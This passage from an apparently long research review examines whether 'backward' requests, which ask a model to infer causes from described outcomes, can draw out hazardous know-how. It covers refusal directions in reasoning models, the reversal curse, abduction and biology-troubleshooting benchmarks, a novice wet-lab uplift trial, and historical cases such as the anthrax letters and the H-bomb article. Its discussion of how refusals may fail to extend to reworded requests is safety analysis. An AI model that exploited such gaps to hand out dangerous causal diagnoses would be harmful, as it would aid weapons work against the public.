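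In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis with different tools. They found that a model's decision to respond and its judgement that a request is safe lay along nearly perpendicular directions, and they align the two by directly calculating a change to the weights. Neither method defines what should count as harmful, so both inherit any mistakes already in the harm signal.

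### When a reasoning model settles on refusing

Zhao and colleagues studied models that answer immediately. Many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning, which lets them work out what an answer would contain. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) investigated when such models decide to refuse.

Four open models received 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote up to five chains of reasoning, then five answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0, a refusal, to 1, full and detailed compliance. If a model's compliance was fixed before it began reasoning, answers from different chains should vary no more than answers from the same chain. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

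| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the reasoning removed between about 40% and over 90% of the variation. Groups of five answers tend to vary slightly less than groups of 25, but that effect is far too small to explain the drop. For many of these prompts, the reasoning evidently helped determine whether the model refused.

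For each of two models, Yamaguchi and colleagues then chose 32 prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the model's reasoning. They restarted the model from successively longer portions of its own reasoning, ten times from each point, to see when the outcome stopped changing. For the DeepSeek Llama model, the outcome was often settled within the first sentence. Openings that meant nearly the same thing could lead it consistently to opposite outcomes. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the DeepSeek Qwen model, which had learned from the same larger model. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually as it reasoned.

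Training may explain the difference. The DeepSeek models learned by imitating another model's reasoning, which may have taught them to write what looks like deliberation without it having much effect on their answers, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about a safety policy. But GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice the size of the DeepSeek Llama model, and the prompts were deliberately unusual, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

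A model can also lose its tendency to refuse at the end of its reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal signal through the reasoning of several models. In poorly aligned models, the signal stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. In better-aligned models, it dropped little or not at all.

Timing could matter more for backward requests than for forward ones. If a request states a harmful aim, a model that decides in its first sentence whether to answer has most of the information it needs. But when the danger lies in a cause the model has yet to work out, an early decision comes before the danger is visible. A model that delayed the decision could identify the cause, recognise that a detailed explanation would be dangerous, and withhold it. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120b responded safely more often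 when it reasoned for longer, which fits this account, although their experiment hid the user's aim rather than the cause of an outcome. Nobody has yet repeated the sentence-by-sentence analysis on requests for a diagnosis.

### The reversal curse

The experiments described so far concern whether a model refuses. Separate research examines whether a model that learned a fact in one order can recall it in the reverse order.

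Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people. Some sentences gave a description followed by a name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each group had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the same order. For facts in this order, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when asked with the name.

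For facts learned with the name first, the model's accuracy was 50.0% in the same order and 0% in reverse. In reverse, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one from the list. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders made no difference.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named correctly and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten tries at each question. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in the training data, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid discussing private individuals.

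Later work traces the problem to the order of the training text. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on facts in one order leaves the weights needed for the other order at zero. In a controlled experiment, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that exposing a model to both orders made it nearly equally accurate in both.

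Newer models still have more difficulty recalling facts when questions are reversed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with questions in both orders. Leading models such as GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they couldn't reliably recall 25 to 33% of them, and they did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. When the models only had to pick the right answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder, which suggests that models often store a fact they fail to produce.

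*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, April 2026) examines what changes inside a model when training overcomes the reversal curse. It uses training methods that hide some of the words in a sentence and have the model fill them in. With standard training, accuracy on reversed questions was near zero. On the invented celebrities, filling in hidden words raised it to 86.4% in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and to 45.0% in Gemma, which reads from left to right like most chat models.

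The improvement depended on training that sometimes hid the item the model would later have to produce, so that the model practised producing it. When training never hid that item, accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets of facts where Coda-Forno and colleagues could run the check.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models able to recall a fact in both orders seemed to store it as two separate entries. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and in Gemma a simple classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. The two entries may still be linked, because the distance measurements averaged only 20 facts and the classifier could detect only linear relationships.

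### Two opposed effects on backward requests

The reversal curse could make backward requests less useful to someone with bad intentions. If the training text mostly names a cause and then describes its effect, a model may recall the cause less reliably when given only the effect. How much this matters probably varies by subject. Medical texts often begin with a symptom and list possible causes, so that order is common in training data. An obscure industrial fault might be described in print only once, from cause to effect.

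The safeguard could also be weaker if a model stores what it learns in one order separately from what it learns in the other, because a refusal learned from forward requests might not extend to backward ones. This would fit the earlier finding that refusals carried over poorly between grammatical forms until the training examples included more of those forms.

The analogy is looser for refusal than for knowledge, however. A reversal test swaps the question and the answer, so the literal reverse of "this request gets a refusal" would be to show the model a refusal and ask which request led to it, which is not a task anyone needs a model to do. A backward request is a new kind of question that should get the same refusal. Models often generalise well in this way, and they over-refuse when they do it too freely. The reversal curse is a reason to check whether refusals carry over to backward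 requests, but it is weak evidence that they don't.

Both effects should also shrink when the relevant information is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 could reverse a fact given in the prompt, since the reversal curse affects only what a model has to recall from training. A user who pastes in a maintenance manual has largely removed the obstacle to working backwards. A reasoning model can sometimes remove it unaided, by writing down candidate causes and checking each against the outcome. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

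The same should apply to a safety policy. A model that has the policy in its prompt, or recalls it while reasoning, can apply a rule about dangerous information regardless of the direction in which the question is asked. Reasoning would then improve both the diagnosis and the chance of a justified refusal. Which would improve more is unknown, and no experiment here tests it.

Diagnosis differs from the reversal curse mainly in that causes don't reverse the way names do. If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", then the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. But although dough that stands too long will collapse, a collapsed loaf may have been underbaked instead. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that swapping two items is a fair test only if the original fact supports the reversed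 one. A model with perfect recall in both directions would still have to choose among the causes it remembered, which depends more on reasoning than on memory.

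## Capability tests: how well models reason from outcomes to causes

A backward request is dangerous only if the model can work out the right cause, or get close enough to help the asker find it. Researchers have tested this skill with logic puzzles, detective stories, medical cases and failed experiments. The best models do far worse than ordinary people on some of these tests and much better than specialists on others.

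### Finding the rule that changed

The most abstract tests require almost no knowledge of the world. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced a framework called Elenchos. A model gets a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a very small notation that can express any computation), and a second copy in which one or more rules may have changed. It has to decide whether any rules changed and, if so, which ones account for the difference in behaviour.

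A pocket calculator can illustrate the task. Calculators normally multiply before they add, so 2 + 3 × 4 comes to 14. If one gives 20 instead, anyone who knows arithmetic can see that something is wrong. The cause is harder to identify, because the calculator might be adding before it multiplies or working from left to right. Entering 2 × 3 + 4 would show which, since adding first gives 14 and working from left to right gives 10.

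The models often noticed that a system had changed but struggled to identify the change. When several altered rules interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. Longer reasoning brought modest gains, though Steiglechner and colleagues consider that finding preliminary.

Noticing a change is about as useful as one of Reiter's diagnoses, which show a repairer where to look. Someone who wants to reproduce the behaviour needs the altered rule itself, and the models did badly at identifying it. But when the fault is invented and the system is formal, a model can't use its main advantage, which is having read a great deal about what usually goes wrong.

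Other abstract tests also show that this kind of inference is hard for models. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally did worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones. Gevers and Daelemans, in *Do You Get the Hint?*, used a board game called Concept, in which players guess a word from clues. People succeed over 90% of the time, but no model tested got above 40%. The models had trouble interpreting what the other player meant by a clue and correcting a first guess as more clues arrived.

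### Using facts that are not in the prompt

A real diagnosis usually depends on background facts that the asker hasn't supplied. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether models can use such facts when they appeared only in the training data. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on descriptions of three invented chatbots. "Pangolin" always replies in German, "Albatross" gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and "Axolotl" uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots talking. The researchers then put sample replies into the conversation as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

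GPT-4o identified only one of the three chatbots from its replies. This was Pangolin, which replies in German, the most conspicuous of the three clues. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, and the next most common name came up less than 1% of the time. However, it had already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies. Replies full of vowels made it less likely to give the correct name, Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed with all three chatbots.

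A further experiment gives slightly better evidence. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in rounds on replies in which more and more words began with a vowel. A copy that had earlier been trained on the description of Axolotl took four rounds to reach 50% vowel-initial words, while a copy without that training took seven. The first copy also called itself Axolotl more often than before for the first few rounds, but this faded.

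A model can sometimes connect an observation to a fact it learned long before, without being reminded of it. Someone trying to misuse the model may therefore not need to know a dangerous fact to benefit from it. The evidence is thin, though, and comes from models now several generations old.

### Proposing an explanation and recognising one

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026), by the same group as the survey *Wiring the 'Why'*, is a much broader comparison. It tested eight models on 50 problems from each of 27 existing sets. For two sets about everyday events, it used the same material both as a multiple-choice test and as a request for a written explanation. The models averaged 84.5% and 82.8% accuracy when choosing from a list, but only 38.2% and 47.5% when writing the explanation themselves.

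The real gap is probably smaller, because guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test and another model graded the written explanations against a single reference answer. Because of underdetermination, a model could lose the mark for a different explanation that fits just as well. Even so, models seem to be better at judging explanations than at thinking of them, and a backward request normally requires the model to think of one.

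Salimi and colleagues also tested what happens when evidence arrives gradually. In one task, models investigated a series of cyberattacks. They received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and named the likely culprit after each turn. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model gave the same name every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. When models could choose what to ask, as a doctor does, the share of their questions that were relevant fell as the interview went on. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best performer overall, that share fell from 52% to 25%.

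These multi-turn results may understate what the models can do, because the researchers turned the models' built-in reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and ran each case only once. But Gevers and Daelemans found the same tendency to keep a first guess. This is a serious fault in diagnosis, because the first cause considered is often just the most common one.

Models do much better on some problems that supply all the evidence at once. In *True Detective*, Del and Fishel collected 191 detective puzzles from a website where the average person solves 47% and the best solvers over 80%. In AbductionBench, the best language model chose the right answer in 73.3% of the puzzles it received. Some of that score might come from memory rather than reasoning, since the puzzles have been public for years.

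### Troubleshooting failed experiments

Much laboratory work consists of finding out why an experiment failed, which means reasoning from effect to cause. The person asking usually wants the experiment to succeed, so the outcome they describe is an obstacle to their project, whereas in the case of the collapsed loaf it is the harm itself. If the project is dangerous, a correct diagnosis advances it directly, because knowing why a step failed is often most of what someone needs to fix it.

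The best-known test of this skill in a dual-use field is the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions, 172 require interpreting an image. Experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions.

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) compared 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, on eight biology tests and ran each test ten times. Over that period, the top score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

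Those scores are now out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the version with images, against 22.1% for experts. Two slightly older Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, scored 55% and 59%. On an earlier implementation of the same test, Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 56%, so differences of a few points between models mean very little. Some scores in this part of the card come from an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, because refusals had been lowering the results. These scores are better evidence of what the model knows than of what it would tell the public.

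The same card includes a test of molecular biology protocols. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the new model scored 70% on troubleshooting protocols, up from a previous best of 67% for any Claude model. It scored 77% on understanding protocols, down from 80%. Finding the fault in a procedure still seems somewhat harder for the model than understanding one, although the two sets of questions may simply differ in difficulty.

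It's striking how much the comparison with people varies between tests:

| Test | Human score | Best model score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, the word-guessing game | Over 90% | 40% or less |
| Detective puzzles | 47% on average, over 80% for the best solvers | 73% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, with images | 22% (experts) | 59% |

The models' lead is greatest where the answer depends most on specialised knowledge, and their results are poor on Elenchos, where knowledge helps least. Knowledge may explain this pattern, but so may other differences between the tests, which used different models and very different people. Still, failures on abstract puzzles don't show that a model can't troubleshoot a real experiment. A model with patchy reasoning but extensive knowledge of how experiments fail could be quite good at that.

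### Planted errors and messy research

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,900 biology tasks, 125 of them on troubleshooting. For each of these 125, an expert changes one thing in a working protocol, such as the temperature of a step, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The model receives the altered protocol and a description of the bad result, and must identify an error that would have caused it. This is almost purely a backward request, from outcome to cause, and the expert has in effect answered the corresponding forward request in choosing the change.

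The test is harder than its predecessor, LAB-Bench. The models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower across the kinds of task that both cover. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop partly to replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones and partly to more realistic material, including longer protocols.

Real troubleshooting is harder still in some ways, because a scientist with a failed experiment doesn't know whether there is exactly one important error or whether it is in the written protocol. The protocol may be correct, and the cause may be a contaminated bottle or an unsteady hand. A model can find a planted error by comparing each step with normal practice, but it can't find a contaminated bottle that way unless the user reports something that points to it.

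*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI and the company Tacit Labs, comes closer to ordinary research. For it, 173 scientists wrote 750 tasks, each of which has a detailed marking scheme. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the available points. Troubleshooting is part of one of the seven kinds of work covered, so the overall scores are some evidence of practical research skill in general rather than of diagnosis in particular.

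GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model specialised for the life sciences, did best of the five models tested, passing 36.1% of the 750 tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, and 171 tasks were never passed by any model. The 453 outside experts who checked the tasks rated them but did not attempt them, so it is hard to tell how a working scientist would have done.

GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but 28.1% of those that came with files or links, as evidence from real experiments often does. It improved on GPT-5.5 most in explaining mechanisms and hardly at all in producing exact outputs. On 109 tasks it earned at least half the points yet passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that such answers are scientifically plausible but miss a constraint, rely on the wrong evidence or contain an incomplete calculation. These answers might well convince people who lack the expertise to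 write them.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Written tests can't show whether a person who gets good answers can use them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone, with goals but no protocols, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus.

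The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using models, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

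Other results slightly favoured the people with models. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

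Records of participants' activity help explain why the models made so little difference. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA assembly task they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Four in ten model users never uploaded a picture, although a picture is often the best way for a novice to describe a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone do a delicate task teaches things that are hard to put into words.

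### What a null result on older models can establish

So few participants finished in either group that the trial could have missed even a large benefit from models. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The main result is compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to models raising it to about 17%.

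The trial also can't set an upper limit on what newer models can do. Most participants' work relied on models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks. Models have since improved, and better models or specialised tools could reduce some of the failures in the trial, such as incorrect DNA sequences. Other obstacles, such as keeping cells free of contamination, depend much less on the model.

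The gap between test scores and laboratory results does carry over. When the trial began, o3 was already scoring twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only questions, and participants could use it as much as they liked, but hardly any of them finished. Access to a model that outscores virologists on written troubleshooting therefore doesn't turn an untrained person into a virologist, at least not within eight weeks. Newer models may narrow the gap, but a higher score on the same written test wouldn't show that they had.

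The tasks were easier than a real project in that the laboratory was already equipped and participants never had to join the steps into a continuous process, but harder in that a determined group could take longer than eight weeks and share the work. The trial also measured every kind of help together, including both instructions and explanations of failures, so the result can't show how much troubleshooting contributed. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same written protocol and letting only half of them consult a model when a step went wrong.

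In the September card, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and it restricts access to the model partly for that reason. This sounds more worrying than the trial's result but doesn't contradict it. Anthropic was judging a later model, and it describes the classification as conservative and made without full confidence, whereas researchers can report an effect from a trial only once the data establish it.

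### Plausible answers and the people who can use them

A plausible explanation may be useful even if it is probably wrong, provided the user can check it quickly. Suppose a model lists five possible causes of a failure, one of them correct, without indicating which. A baker who can test a cause in an afternoon will find the right one within five afternoons. A scientist whose experiment takes two weeks might need ten weeks, which is longer than the entire novice trial. The search is shorter if a better model ranks the causes well or a more skilled user rules some out.

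The user's skill also affects whether the model's errors are caught. In exercises with biologists and chemists, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale by a factor of ten or more and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. It readily revised its plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it usually caught the errors, while those who didn't carried them into their plans.

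This suggests that people with expertise between that of a novice and a leading specialist have the most to gain from a model's diagnoses. They know enough to describe a failure accurately and reject a bad suggestion, but not enough to have found the cause themselves. Anthropic's card describes a small exercise with people like this, in which teams planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Each team paired biologists with someone skilled at using models. Specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher than general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams and no laboratory work, the exercise can't show that the generalists could have carried out their plans. No trial has yet had trained generalists troubleshoot a failing laboratory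 experiment with a current model.

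## Case reports: what investigators learn by working back from outcomes

People worked back from outcomes in dual-use fields long before language models existed. The FBI tried to trace the anthrax mailed to newsrooms and senators in 2001. A journalist pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb in 1979. In 1942, a Soviet physicist detected secret research because journals had stopped mentioning it. In computer security, a published patch can show outsiders where the flaw was. Such inferences sometimes produce an attribution, a conclusion about who or what was responsible, and sometimes a method that someone else could use.

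### The anthrax letters

Twenty-two people developed anthrax in the autumn of 2001, and five of them died. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) describes an inquiry that took investigators 600,000 hours and drew on 29 laboratories.

Scientists soon identified the strain as Ames, which many laboratories kept for research. The Justice Department counted 15 such laboratories in the United States and three abroad, so the FBI needed a way to tell their stocks apart. Bacteria slowly accumulate mutations, so a stock can come to differ slightly from others of the same strain. *Now, the story can be told* (2011), a University of Maryland account, explains that researchers found four mutations in the letter material that could serve as a fingerprint.

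The FBI then collected 1,070 samples of the strain. According to an appendix to the National Academies review, eight of the 1,059 samples with tabulated results had all four mutations. Seven came from the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and the eighth came from an institute that had received material from Fort Detrick. The FBI traced the match to a single flask at Fort Detrick.

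Backward inference had cut the candidates by more than 99%, an impressive result, but the Justice Department went further and said it had "conclusively identified" the flask as the parent of the letter material. The National Research Council committee found the genetic results consistent with that origin but not proof of it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's stock. The FBI's instructions for preparing samples had also been imprecise, and the committee couldn't be sure that the collection covered every laboratory with the strain.

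Some of this underdetermination was avoidable. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to test whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but nobody carried them out. *Anthrax* (2014), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the FBI had included no measures of uncertainty when interpreting the genetic evidence. The auditors took no position on the FBI's conclusion about who was responsible.

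The Justice Department had concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at Fort Detrick, acted alone. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial, and the committee offered no view on anyone's guilt. In its reply to the review, the department said the science had supplied leads and the investigation as a whole had settled the case. That division of labour is reasonable, but it means the most sophisticated backward reasoning in the case didn't establish the attribution by itself.

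The letter material revealed even less about how it was made. The Justice Department had inferred from its quality that the sender must have had significant technical skill, but the committee found no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time involved. It thought the work could have taken anywhere from a few days to several months, and it couldn't identify where the work was done.

This is somewhat reassuring, since the investigators had the actual material and years to study it, while a person questioning a chat model may have only a description. But the committee was asking which method the sender had used. Even if the evidence can't settle that, specialists might still be able to name a method that works.

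### What forensic scientists publish

The FBI limited what its outside scientists knew. Steven Salzberg, who led the Maryland analysis, recalled that his team mostly worked on samples of unknown origin, handed over its report and then heard almost nothing for five years. The team could not discuss the work publicly for nearly a decade. Such secrecy prevents any one contributor from seeing the whole case, but it also delays criticism from other scientists.

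The National Research Council committee chose not to examine classified material because it wanted its report to be public. Its contract required the roughly 9,000 pages of scientific records it first received to go into a public file when the report came out. When the committee learned late in its work that samples from an overseas site had given inconsistent results, it could only recommend that someone else review the classified records.

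Forensic scientists have strong reasons to publish. Their findings may become evidence in court, so their methods have to withstand legal scrutiny and independent testing, as *Methods used in microbial forensics and epidemiological investigations for stronger health systems* explains. But some of the questions they try to answer are ones a person planning an attack would also ask. *Bioattribution Needs a Coherent International Approach to Improve Global Biosecurity* lists three questions: how someone prepared an agent, where it came from, and who was involved.

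Investigators can often publish an attribution without revealing how the material was prepared. The Maryland team published how it had matched samples, and later produced an open-source tool that agencies can download to fingerprint microbes. Other scientists can check a match like this without learning how to prepare the material. *Forensic applications of the skin microbiome*, a review of what bacteria on the skin can reveal, advises laboratories to keep only the information that the stated forensic purpose requires. This privacy rule is meant to protect people's health records and habits, but it would suit hazardous findings just as well.

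### A weapon design from open sources

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article on how the hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He drew on open sources and interviews. The magazine asked the US Department of Energy to check the article's accuracy. The department replied that it contained restricted data, offered to help rewrite those parts, and sued when the magazine refused.

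Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* gives the article's subtitle as "To Know How Is to Ask Why". The subtitle describes a kind of abduction, in which a writer starts from weapons known to work and asks what design would explain them.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. Judge Robert Warren (1979) accepted that some of it was public but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not. He gave weight to the skill of putting the facts together, since the author had to recognise which were relevant and either ask the right questions or guess well. He cited as a precedent the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Taylor also reasoned backward, but he learned the size of the explosion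 rather than how to cause one.

The experts disagreed about how much skill Morland's inference required. Hans Bethe, a physicist whose statement the government submitted, did not believe that scientists outside government weapons programmes knew the concepts. A statement for the other side, printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, said that an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work out the central idea from public documents. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told officials he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so readily discover such an important secret.

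Asked whether the article was a do-it-yourself guide, Warren answered "Probably not", because building the weapon would still take a large industry and a team of capable scientists. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. As an example of how long a dead end can last, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a seemingly elementary point, which no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. On this view, nearly all of the uplift would go to states that already had most of what they needed.

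Suppressing the article suggested that it was accurate, because an objection to particular lines implies that those lines are right. The magazine had asked the government to check the article's accuracy, and the lawsuit more or less did so. Warren wrote in his published findings that the disputed account was more accurate than anything in the open literature. The government also created new secrets by trying to prove its case. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report kept in CIA files, says that government lawyers described some of their own sealed court papers as more sensitive than the article.

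Warren tried to avoid a ruling by proposing that five mediators, including weapons scientists and representatives of the press, work through the disputed passages with both sides. When that failed, he issued an injunction against publication. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* recounts that other publications printed their own stories about the bomb during the appeal. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979.

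The outcome shows that courts struggle to contain an idea that several people can reach independently. The idea may still have been harmful, since a country that had used it to save a year of work would have had no reason to announce that.

### A silence in the journals

Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) learned from what scientists had stopped publishing. In the spring of 1939, a group of physicists worried about nuclear weapons tried to restrict what their colleagues published on chain reactions. The historian Spencer Weart found that this self-censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the disappearance of atomic research from the journals to the end of 1940.

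In *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a 1990 letter to *Physics Today*, the physicist Abraham Pais describes what followed. Flyorov noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. He concluded that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet effort.

Anyone with a good library could read the journals, but hardly anyone except Flyorov could have drawn this conclusion from them. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, so he knew which papers to expect. A reader from another field would not have noticed that they were missing.

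The silence had other possible explanations. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, nuclear research in the Soviet Union had stopped because most physicists were doing other war work. For all Flyorov could tell from the journals, the same might have happened abroad. He also couldn't tell from the silence how far anyone had got. German scientists had stopped publishing too, but in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway says that Germany essentially decided against building a bomb.

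Flyorov's letter probably did not start the Soviet project, although it is often credited with doing so. The museum's profile *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. A stolen British report concluding that a bomb was feasible had already reached Moscow in October 1941. Officials did not act on it, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap and partly because the German army was approaching the city. Stalin ordered work to begin in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived by another route.

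The stolen report was also much more useful than the silence. When Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, finally read it, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had believed. Kurchatov's deputy and his team still checked for themselves everything they received from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the American project, because they couldn't be sure it was reliable.

A false lead could have set the Soviets back more than having no lead. Pais remembered that Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the American bomb laboratory, hoped Fuchs had passed on everything he knew about the hydrogen bomb, since this would delay them by several years. Holloway's research later confirmed that the early ideas Fuchs reported were misleading.

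Publishing also had risks. In 1940 the physicist Rudolf Peierls published a calculation that two Soviet physicists then relied on, and he later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Scientists in his position could release a result, or withhold it and leave a conspicuous gap. Many of their colleagues thought secrecy was hardly worth the effort. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that a group of former Manhattan Project scientists argued after the war that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts and secrecy would slow them only slightly.

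### Repairs that reveal the flaw

A company that fixes a security flaw has to send the fix, called a patch, to its customers, some of whom may be hostile. A skilled reader can compare the program before and after the patch and work out what the flaw was. The security researcher Tod Beardsley argues that patches therefore "tell the whole story" to anyone with the skill to read them, and that AI is extending this skill to many more people. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but the reasoning is sound, because a patch records exactly what the programmer changed.

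Knowledge of the flaw helps an attacker only against people who haven't yet installed the patch. Security researchers manage this period through coordinated disclosure, which the CERT Coordination Center defines as a process for "reducing adversary advantage" while someone fixes the flaw.

Someone who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the maintainers, who prepare a patch before telling the public. Keeping the flaw private is harder in open-source projects because outsiders can normally see changes to the code. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to write the patch in private and keep an embargo list of people who may hear about the flaw early. According to CERT/CC's *Response process*, the patch usually comes out with an advisory that describes the flaw and how to apply the fix.

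The hard decisions concern timing. CERT/CC warns that announcing a flaw without offering a remedy can give attackers the advantage, though an advisory sometimes comes out first. Beardsley objects to companies releasing a patch and withholding the explanation for weeks. Skilled attackers can work out the flaw from the patch anyway, so the delay mostly leaves customers uninformed when they decide how urgently to install it. He accepts a short delay in a few cases, such as software with a small audience. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, and acknowledges that the parties often disagree about the answers.

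Coordinated disclosure works for software because a vulnerability has to stay secret only until people install the patch. Dangerous knowledge in biology or chemistry often has no equivalent of a patch. A model developer that applied the security industry's schedule to those subjects would be delaying disclosure with no date after which it became safe.

### Access, expertise and what the inference produced

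| Case | Evidence available | Expertise needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters | The material itself, samples from many laboratories and police powers | Specialists in many fields | A strong lead on the source, but no method |
| Hydrogen bomb article | Public documents and interviews | Disputed, though the author was a journalist | An account of a design, of use mainly to states |
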